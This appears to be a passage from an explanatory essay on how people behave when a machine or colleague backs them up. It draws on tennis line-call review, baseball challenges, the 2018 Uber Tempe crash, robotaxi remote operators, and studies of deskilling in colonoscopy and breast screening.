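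Other comparisons are too small to be conclusive. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in the state of Victoria that let single nurses check medicines that had previously needed two. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months, against five in the same months of the previous year. With so few reports, the error rate could have doubled or halved without anyone being able to tell. Incident reports also include only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to report, and with a single checker there is one fewer person to notice them.

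*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from hospitals' own policies. Eight of the 30 units where a second nurse checked the preparation of all drugs reported five or more errors a year, compared with 24 of the 34 where the second nurse checked only high-risk drugs and 9 of the 24 with no second check. The difference between units that checked every drug and those with no second check was not significant. A partial check is unlikely to be worse than none, so the units probably differed in their patients or in how readily they reported errors, or some had introduced checks for high-risk drugs because they were already having problems.

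A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm compared with single-checking. Zhao and colleagues report that the review identified only three good-quality studies. One found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that most comparative studies did not define independent checking or did not investigate whether nurses did it.

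The hospital studies therefore provide little evidence on whether a truly independent second check works. A study that finds no benefit may have compared one nurse with two nurses who skipped the check half the time and primed each other the rest. That result is still useful to a hospital deciding whether to keep its existing policy, since its own nurses may check the same way. A hospital designing a new procedure can learn more from the laboratory results about what two people can achieve, although the participants knew that researchers were recording their work and had no patients waiting.

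### Should the second checker see the first result?

Cymek found almost no difference between blinded and unblinded pairs. In the last quarter of the session, blinded pairs found 70% of the targets and unblinded pairs found 67%. Seeing the marks made second inspectors a little faster, but expecting a partner to see them made first inspectors a little slower, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

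Cymek cites a Dutch study of real-world breast screening in which blinded double reading found marginally more cancers than unblinded reading, but also produced slightly more false alarms. This is what one would expect if second readers need stronger evidence to disagree with a colleague when they can see the colleague's verdict.

Whether the second checker should see the first one's results depends on what the second check is for. If the first radiologist finds 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, then among 1,000 women of whom 6 have a tumour, she flags about 55, and only about one in ten of those has a tumour. A colleague needs to know whom she flagged to concentrate on those women and clear many of the healthy ones. Unblinding is most useful in cases like this, where false alarms are common and harmful and a flagged case deserves a careful second opinion. Cymek's experiment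 did not test this benefit, because the scripted partner never made a false mark for the second inspector to remove. Her unblinded pairs made more false alarms than individuals did, since a mark by either member counted.

Finding what the first radiologist missed is a different task. Her 0.6 missed tumours are among about 945 unflagged images, and a colleague who knows she is skilled has strong reason to skim them. Unblinding the second checker is likely to reduce detections most when the first is usually excellent but has occasional lapses, the second has other work to do, and a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. All three conditions apply to a nurse who checks the dose of a dangerous drug at the end of a busy shift, so she should work out the dose before she sees the syringe.

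## How people decide when a machine can correct them

A nurse who draws up a dose knows that a colleague may check it, but in some jobs the backup is a machine. In 2006, professional tennis tournaments began to let players challenge an official's call. After a challenge, a camera system called Hawk-Eye showed on a large screen where the ball had landed. Officials knew that the system might reverse their calls in front of the crowd, but they received no advice from it before making a call, so automation bias could not affect their decisions.

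A tennis official whose calls Hawk-Eye can overturn might take less care, because the system would catch her mistakes, or more care, because a mistake would now embarrass her. She might also watch the ball as carefully as before but change how sure she must be before calling it out. Less care would increase both kinds of mistake, balls wrongly called in and balls wrongly called out, while more care would reduce both. A change in how sure she must be would produce more of one kind and fewer of the other, so a study that counts only total errors could miss it.

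Baseball umpires varied how carefully they judged pitches and how readily they called strikes long before a machine could overrule them. The umpire behind home plate judges every pitch the batter does not swing at. The pitch is a strike if it passes through an imaginary box called the strike zone, and a ball if it misses. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed over a million calls from 2009 to 2011. Umpires called fewer strikes when one more would put the batter out, and more when another ball would let him walk. Umpires are also more accurate when a call matters more to the result, according to research described in Maryland Today's *MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*.

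### Line calls before and after Hawk-Eye

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared officials' calls in 698 men's tennis matches played between 2005 and 2008. Players could challenge calls in 589 of the matches but not in the other 109. Hawk-Eye was already recording where each ball landed in those 109, so the researchers could judge both groups by the same standard. They had to infer most of the calls from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out and the player who hit it still won the point, the officials must have treated it as in. The researchers used records of challenges to identify the original calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed.

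Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, officials wrongly called about 25% in without review, and the share was 8.6 percentage points higher with review. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out was 4.1 points lower with review. A shift in threshold would produce this pattern, with officials becoming more willing to call close balls in. They called "in" on 42.8% of all balls within 20 mm of the line without review and 49.0% with it. If such balls land on either side about equally often, officials had been calling too many out, and review brought their calls closer to an even split.

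Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials took less care overall. Within 100 mm of the line, the rate of initial errors was 1.1 percentage points lower with review (standard error 0.8), from a base of roughly 14%. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about 0.5. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 version of the tennis study as showing fewer overall errors on close calls, but the November 2026 version does not treat the improvement as established.

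The average also combines different results for serves and other shots. Officials' initial error rate fell by 2.3 percentage points on other shots (standard error 1.2) and barely changed on serves overall, but it rose by 7.3 points on serves within 20 mm of the line. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, says in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* that the two tasks require different kinds of attention, because an official knows roughly when and where a serve will land. Serves are also much faster, so extra care may improve those calls less.

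### Why officials might prefer to call a ball in

If officials let a rally continue after a ball lands out, and Hawk-Eye then shows the mistake, reversing the call settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call is harder to correct because it has already stopped play. The chair umpire must judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, then either award the point or order a replay, and the players may dispute that decision too.

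Suppose an official wants to keep the expected cost to herself as low as possible. She should call a ball in when

p > C_in / (C_in + C_out)

where p is the chance that the ball was in, C_in is what a wrong "in" call costs her, and C_out is what a wrong "out" call costs her. If the costs are equal, she calls the ball in when she thinks this more than 50% likely. If review makes a wrong "out" call one and a half times as costly as a wrong "in" call, her threshold falls to 40%.

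An official who only wanted to avoid being reversed would have shifted towards calling balls out, because challenges corrected 21.6% of the mistaken "out" calls within 100 mm of the line, compared with 33.8% of the mistaken "in" calls. This model can explain the actual shift towards "in" only if a reversed "out" call was at least 1.6 times as bad for officials as a reversed "in" call, assuming that the two mistakes were equally bad for them before review.

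Officials may instead have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many balls out. After review began, the share of close balls they called "in" rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month, which is consistent with either gradual learning or a growing wish to avoid arguments. Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

### Whether review caused the shift

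Tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it were played earlier, so something else might have changed officials' calls. Almog and colleagues found that balls landed at similar distances from the line and travelled at similar speeds in matches with and without review. Allowing for speed, score, round and the tournament's rank barely changed the results. A leading official from the time told them that the training, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had stayed much the same.

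The study's most demanding check used only tournaments that had matches both with and without review in the data. It measured the shift as the change in errors just outside the line minus the average change in the two 20 mm bands just inside it. The shift was 14.5 points in the full sample and 10.2 in the restricted one. The smaller figure was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so the check supports a causal explanation but does not establish it.

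After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials tended to lean the other way on later close calls in the same match. Almog and colleagues compared reversed calls with challenged calls that Hawk-Eye upheld, since those also put the official under scrutiny. Relative to upheld calls, a reversed "out" call was followed by an extra shift of 11.5 points towards "in", and a reversed "in" call by an extra shift of 6.7 points towards "out". The difference between these shifts was not significant, although another analysis did find a stronger response to reversed "out" calls. The evidence that officials respond to reversals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they particularly dread having an "out" call reversed.

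### What review is worth

A tournament deciding whether to pay for Hawk-Eye might forecast its effect by working out how many of the officials' existing mistakes it would correct. This forecast would be wrong if officials changed their calls once the system arrived. The table compares the forecast with what happened, using raw error rates for balls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 close calls | No review | Forecast after review, if officials don't change | Initial calls with review | Left after review |
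|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called in | 5.6 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Wrongly called out | 8.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Final decisions contained about a third fewer mistakes with review than without it. This fits Martin's remark to Kellogg Insight that the decisions are "way better" even though officials' behaviour changed. The forecast underestimates the number of mistaken "in" calls and overestimates the number of mistaken "out" calls.

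To put a value on this, Almog and colleagues calculated the saving per call for each kind of mistake as

E⁰w − E¹[(1 − η)w + ηk]

Here E⁰ and E¹ are the shares of calls that are initially wrong without and with review, and η is the share of those mistakes that review corrects. The loss from an uncorrected mistake is w, and the loss from correcting one, such as by replaying an interrupted point, is k. The simple forecast uses E⁰ in place of E¹.

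If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, the full calculation justifies spending about 32% more on review than the forecast does. The forecast overstates the value of review once a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Almog and colleagues illustrate this with a system that costs $50,000 per court per week, or $80 per close call. If a mistaken "out" call costs the organisers $400 and a mistaken "in" call $4,000, the forecast savings of about $83 per call would justify buying the system, but the savings under the full calculation, about $74, would not.

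These calculations use the raw fall in initial errors, which is 1.4 points. After statistical adjustment, the fall is 1.1 points, and that estimate is uncertain. The 32% is therefore much less certain than the principle behind it. A buyer who ignores how people respond to a backup can overestimate or underestimate its value.

### Baseball's new challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a similar arrangement in 2026. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can ask an automated system to review the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system upholds the umpire's call. According to *Inside Baseball* (2026), 54% of players and coaches preferred this arrangement to human umpires alone or full automation.

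Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges, 53.6% of which overturned the umpire's call. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimated where umpires switched from calling balls to calling strikes, and how sharply. In 2026 the zone that umpires called shrank by more than earlier trends predicted, while the sharpness of the switch continued on its existing trend. As in tennis, umpires seem to have moved their threshold without any clear change in how well they told balls from strikes.

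The league also changed the definition of the strike zone that season, which makes this result much harder to interpret. The old rulebook described a three-dimensional space whose height depended on the batter's stance. The automated system uses a flat rectangle 17 inches wide that extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. An umpire who called fewer strikes in 2026 may have been avoiding reversals or applying the new definition. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the difference between the zones, but every umpire got the new zone and the challenges at the same time, so they had no comparison group with only one of the changes.

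The same problem affects the error rates. Under the new definition of the strike zone, umpires wrongly called strikes on 41.9% of fastballs just outside the zone in earlier seasons and 25.0% in 2026. But some of the earlier calls may have been correct under the definition used at the time.

Responses to individual reversals are easier to interpret because all of them happened under the new definition. After the system changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game than they did after a challenge that upheld a ball. After it changed a strike to a ball, they seemed to call a smaller zone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues detected neither adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, though they could not rule out a small lasting effect.

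Another 2026 paper, *Avoiding Being Caught* by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, suggests that umpires respond strategically. As Almog and colleagues summarise it, umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when the pressure from challenges is uneven.

Many wrong calls go unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it about 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side about 31% to 65%. Players cannot see exactly where a pitch passed, and an unsuccessful challenge leaves the team with fewer for later. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a first inning in which Starling Marte took a called third strike with two runners on base. Public tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but he did not challenge the call, and the inning ended. Tennis officials and baseball umpires therefore cannot count on the machine to fix their mistakes, and they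 might take less care if it caught all of them.

Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, studied minor-league umpires who heard an automated system's call through an earpiece before announcing it. Their accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the system, then fell to 2.0 points below its original level when they later worked without it. Under a challenge system, by contrast, umpires keep practising because they make every call themselves, which may help protect their skill. The sharpness of umpires' calls did not fall below its trend in 2026, which is consistent with this, but one season is too short to show a slow decline.

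### Whether a safety net encourages risk

A driver who trusts her car to brake in an emergency might follow other cars more closely to arrive sooner. Sagan described this overcompensation in his argument about nuclear guards. The sports studies cannot test it because officials gain nothing by taking risks.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, used a standard laboratory risk-taking task in which participants inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a small sum, but participants lose the balloon's earnings if it bursts, which happens after an unpredictable number of pumps. In the first experiment, 55 students averaged 17.0 pumps on unburst balloons when they pumped by hand, and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they told it to stop. Automation made them more cautious, although some may have stopped early because the computer kept pumping while they were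 deciding.

The computer did all the pumping in the second experiment, and the 43 participants had varying control over how it started. They averaged 21.7 pumps when they chose the starting moment themselves and 20.5 when the computer chose it. They also felt less in control (a weaker "sense of agency") when the computer did more, and Chen and Zhang concluded that this feeling explained the greater caution.

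The third experiment came closest to a safety net. The 51 participants knew whether they had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of seeing a warning flash when the balloon reached about half its capacity. They averaged 32.5, 34.6 and 37.4 pumps respectively, so they took more risk when the system was more reliable. But the number of burst balloons did not change significantly. A participant who saw the warning after 30 pumps could work out that the balloon would last for at least 54, so it was sensible to use the warning to keep pumping.

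Chen and Zhang again attribute part of the effect to a sense of agency, but participants rated their control after each balloon, when they already knew the result. The feeling of control may have come from a long, profitable run rather than led them to pump for longer. Also, nothing in these experiments could rescue a participant who had pumped too far. A closer test would sometimes let participants keep their money after a burst and measure whether they then pumped more.

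The driving research that Chen and Zhang cite includes simulator studies of speed and following distance around automated driving, and work linking lane-keeping systems to riskier behaviour. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the person until a collision is close, so studies of cars that steer themselves are weak evidence about whether drivers take more risks with automatic braking. Crash rates alone cannot show this either, because they combine the crashes the brakes prevent with the effects of any change in how people drive. Researchers would need to measure speed and following distance before the brakes intervene, just as Almog and colleagues separated the officials' initial calls from the final decisions.

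### Public and silent correction

When a phone automatically corrects a typing error, the typist avoids the consequences and may not notice that she made one. A tennis official, by contrast, learns of her mistake immediately when Hawk-Eye reverses her call, and so does everyone in the stadium. She can use that information to judge the next close ball, and the reversal gives her a reason to be careful even though the call has been corrected.

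That reason can offset the temptation to rely on the backup. In the earlier example, an office worker stopped checking once a reviewer caught half of all errors, and being corrected had no downside for the worker. If each correction were public and felt as bad to the worker as about 170 minutes of extra work, checking would be worthwhile again.

The tennis study cannot show how much of the officials' response came from publicity. Television broadcasters were already using Hawk-Eye replays to expose wrong calls before the challenge system was introduced. Review added immediate reversals during the match and the awkward decision of whether to replay the point. Hawk-Eye is also almost always right, and people may feel less shame when corrected by a less accurate machine, which they can plausibly blame.

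Public correction can also encourage people to avoid the mistake that embarrasses them most, even if another mistake does more harm. Suppose a hospital installs software that publicly overrules radiologists when they clear a woman who has a tumour, but never when they recall a healthy woman. By the same reasoning as for the tennis official, the radiologists would lower their threshold for recall and recall more healthy women. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many extra recalls the hospital would accept to find one more tumour.

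## People as the fallback for an automated system

When a self-steering car drives, the person in the driver's seat is the fallback. The roles are reversed in tennis, where the official makes the call and a machine is the backup.

### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and do it. Suppose her car is following a van at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when the van swerves out of the lane and reveals a broken-down car 120 metres ahead. Her own car does not slow down. Full braking would stop it in 60 metres, so she can travel another 60 metres before she has to brake, which takes 2 seconds. In general, the time she has before she must be braking fully is

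t = D/v − v/(2a)

where D is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the deceleration under full braking (7.5 metres per second squared in this example). If she takes 2.2 seconds instead of 2, she hits the car at about 21 mph.

A long spell without driving can slow a driver's response at every step. She may notice a broken-down car ahead late because she has been looking elsewhere. Once she sees it, she has to work out whether her own car has detected it and is about to brake, which she never has to do when she drives herself. Waiting to find out seems reasonable because the car has always braked before, but she travels 30 metres every second she waits. Then she has to get her hands and feet back to the controls. If the car has done nearly all her driving for a year, she may also brake and steer less well than she used to.

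People who have been watching a machine do a task perform worse when they have to take it over, because they have lost track of the situation, lost some of their skill, or both. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge described both losses among plant operators in 1983. A driver can lose track of the traffic in seconds, while skill fades over months or years.

### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

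Carmakers often try to keep drivers ready by making them watch the road and hold the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Victor and colleagues, tested whether that is enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the driver had to act to avoid.

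The researchers explicitly told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and gave them reminders during the drive. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 38%.

These drivers had looked where they needed to, which is the first step of the takeover, but they failed at a later step. A camera tracking their gaze would therefore not have detected a problem. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mismatched expectations, saying that drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. The drivers had been told that the car might fail, but 30 minutes of faultless driving gave them reason to expect that it would not.

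The test track may have raised the number of crashes, because drivers may have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm and so waited longer than they would on a public road. The 28% also includes drivers who hit the rubbish bag, some of whom may have thought that running over it was safer than swerving. Even allowing for both points, checking that drivers are watching the road and holding the wheel is not a good test of whether they are ready to act. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make the driver's role completely clear to her.

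### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

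| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
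| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay before hard braking to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The engineers were counting on the operator to step in during the delay and when the system could no longer prevent a crash.

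She was streaming a television show on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. For the lower figure, the board assumed that the operator first noticed the woman 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a bend 243 feet away. The formula above gives about 2.7 seconds from that point, so 2 seconds looks like a conservative estimate. The actual operator had about one second after she looked up to understand the situation, decide and act.

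She could take over when she knew she had to. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came a fifth of a second before impact. An alert sent as soon as the system predicted the collision would still have been too late if she had again needed 3 seconds. An operator in this car therefore had to notice the system's failures without being alerted, and those are the failures people detected worst in the monitoring experiments described earlier.

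#### The backups Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other 3. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham, a British research organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

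Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had also put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The change came less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), which noted that General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise used two people per car. A lone Uber operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, though the operator in the crash was not using it at the time.

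The board thought that a second person would have provided another chance to spot the hazard and a reminder of the operator's duties. In the experiments on shared monitoring, a second crew member did little to reduce errors with an automated aid, which gives some reason for doubt. The second person in Uber's cars had also spent part of the time looking at a laptop. But the reminder would probably have helped more than the second chance to spot the hazard, because anyone in the passenger seat would have seen that the driver was watching television, and few drivers would do that for half an hour beside a colleague.

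#### What the board said about complacency

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. It attributed these failures, and Uber's weak supervision of operators, to an inadequate safety culture.

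Her behaviour was certainly complacent, but it is harder to say how she became so. The show was already streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not merely drift during an uneventful drive. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had perhaps learned that nothing would happen. The board had no direct evidence of what she was thinking, so it inferred this sort of explanation from research on automation. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

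The evidence about supervision is more direct. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber knew that some operators broke the ban, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 who had used phones, then dismissed 9 and retrained the other 9. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of this operator before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

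An organisation that relies on a person as its fallback can easily blame that person for the whole failure. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, applies Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to people in this position, who absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The board spread the blame somewhat more widely, criticising the company and Arizona's oversight as well as the operator.

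When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and removed the one-second delay. The cameras address inattention, and the emergency braking provides a backup that does not depend on the operator's attention. Cameras alone would not have helped the Volvo test drivers who were already looking at the obstacle.

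### Robotaxis with monitors and remote staff

By 2025, robotaxi companies were using people as backups mainly in the car and at remote sites. A safety monitor in the car can intervene, much as Uber's operator was meant to. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, remote staff at most companies typically advise the driving software, while Tesla also lets its remote operators drive the car.

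Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors on board, and began testing cars without them in December. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* covers the start of passenger rides without monitors and unconfirmed claims that the monitors were following in other cars. Few cars ran without monitors at first. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cites a tracking website that had counted 37 Tesla robotaxis in Austin. At most 8 of them had run without a monitor, and at least 4 of those had not been seen for 30 days.

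At least two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Engadget reports that both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Each monitor could see the road directly, while the remote operator was watching from a distance. The monitors may have assumed that the remote operator was now responsible, or may have had too little time to intervene, but the crash reports do not show which.

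Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four later Tesla crash reports to the US road safety regulator, one of them formally classified as a remote-operator collision. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, November 2026), from a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in the latest crash data. These counts may overlap, and a crash rate can't be calculated from them without knowing how often remote operators took over without hitting anything. Companies also tend to call on remote operators when a car is already stuck somewhere awkward, so the operators' record would look worse than average even if they drove well.

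A remote operator starts a takeover with less information than a monitor has, because she has not been following the trip and has to work out what is happening from video. That matters little if the car has stopped and can wait for her answer. But at 65 mph on a freeway, a car covers about 29 metres every second and will usually have crashed or recovered before she understands the problem. A car without a monitor therefore has to be its own fallback in an emergency, and remote staff can help only once it has stopped or slowed down.

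How well driverless cars meet that requirement on fast roads is unsettled. In November 2026 Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, stopped using US freeways after California banned its cars from them. Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that the company called the restriction temporary.

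### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

None of the failures in Tempe came from a lack of driving skill. The operator had completed three weeks of training, including practice with pedestrian dummies, and an ordinary driver paying attention could probably have stopped. Loss of skill is a different problem because it would show up even when a person was fully attentive and knew the machine was off.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer, including a common type called adenomas. Software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

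Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to help detect adenomas. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

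Something other than the software might have caused the fall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or periods at random, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Detection rates can change with the season, the workload or the kind of patient who comes in. If doctors found adenomas in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, a drop in the share of older patients from 42% to 12% would produce the whole fall with no change in skill. A shift that large would be hard to miss, and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors (odds ratio 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89). But smaller differences could have contributed, and the researchers could adjust only for what they measured.

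Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Pedersen and colleagues, whose study is described below, cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used detection software. A doctor who has learned to wait for the software to draw a box may keep looking in the same way when it is off. She would still recognise an adenoma as well as ever but would search less of the screen, a habit that might disappear within weeks.

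Other researchers have taken the result as a warning that needs confirmation. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on AI in bowel examinations, advises caution about the finding but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave beyond its immediate effect on detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the result an early signal and says it found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians performed worse without AI after they had used it.

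#### Later studies

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

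| Share of examinations with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Three of the six experienced doctors found more than before, and three found less.

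The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using the software in their other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors go back to working alone. A temporary harm is more consistent with a changed habit of looking than with a lasting loss of skill. The Norwegian study also did not count growths under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to the smallest ones. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the software, which suggests that they never came to rely on it.

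The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which only just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. These doctors were also improving with practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some harm.

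Two other studies give weak evidence that the software does no harm. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software held steady for three years after the software was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. Over three years, doctors could have improved for many other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better when working independently than those who had trained conventionally. That study used past records of only six doctors, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start.

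The minor-league umpires described in the previous section did slightly worse once they stopped hearing the machine's calls. As with the Polish doctors, this could be because they lost skill or because they got used to judging less carefully.

#### Telling the two problems apart

A hospital could distinguish lost skill from a changed habit by testing its doctors on recorded examinations, with some growths in the centre of the picture and similar ones at the edge. Doctors who no longer recognise the central growths have lost skill, while those who miss only the ones at the edge are searching badly. Repeating the test after several weeks without the software would show how quickly either problem fades.

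The remedy worth funding depends on whether the person's skill has faded or their attention has lapsed. Practice without the machine can restore a fading skill, which is why airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, but the Tempe operator did not need more driving practice. An alert to look up can help a distracted driver, but it would not help a doctor who is already studying the screen and no longer recognises what it shows.

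## Adding a computer aid or replacing the second reader in breast screening

In many breast screening programmes, two people already read every mammogram, so a programme can use software to help both readers, replace one of them, or select which women need two. In colonoscopy, a hospital can usually only add software to the doctor's work, because no colleague is checking the same images.

### One reader, two readers and arbitration

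In the United States, mammograms usually get a single reading, in which one radiologist decides whether to recall a woman for further tests. Most other countries with screening programmes use double reading, in which two people judge each mammogram. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied five British screening services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's verdict.

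Arbitration varies between countries. In Germany, two readers who disagree discuss the case with a senior radiologist, while in Britain each service sets its own rule. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two London centres. One arbitrated only disagreements (3.9% of women), while the other arbitrated every case that either reader had flagged (11.3%). Their final results were nearly identical, with specificities of 96.4% and 96.6%.

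Leaving out arbitration can increase recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, includes a German simulation in which either the software or one radiologist could recall a woman without further review. This arrangement would have recalled up to 25.5% of women, compared with 13.4% under ordinary double reading.

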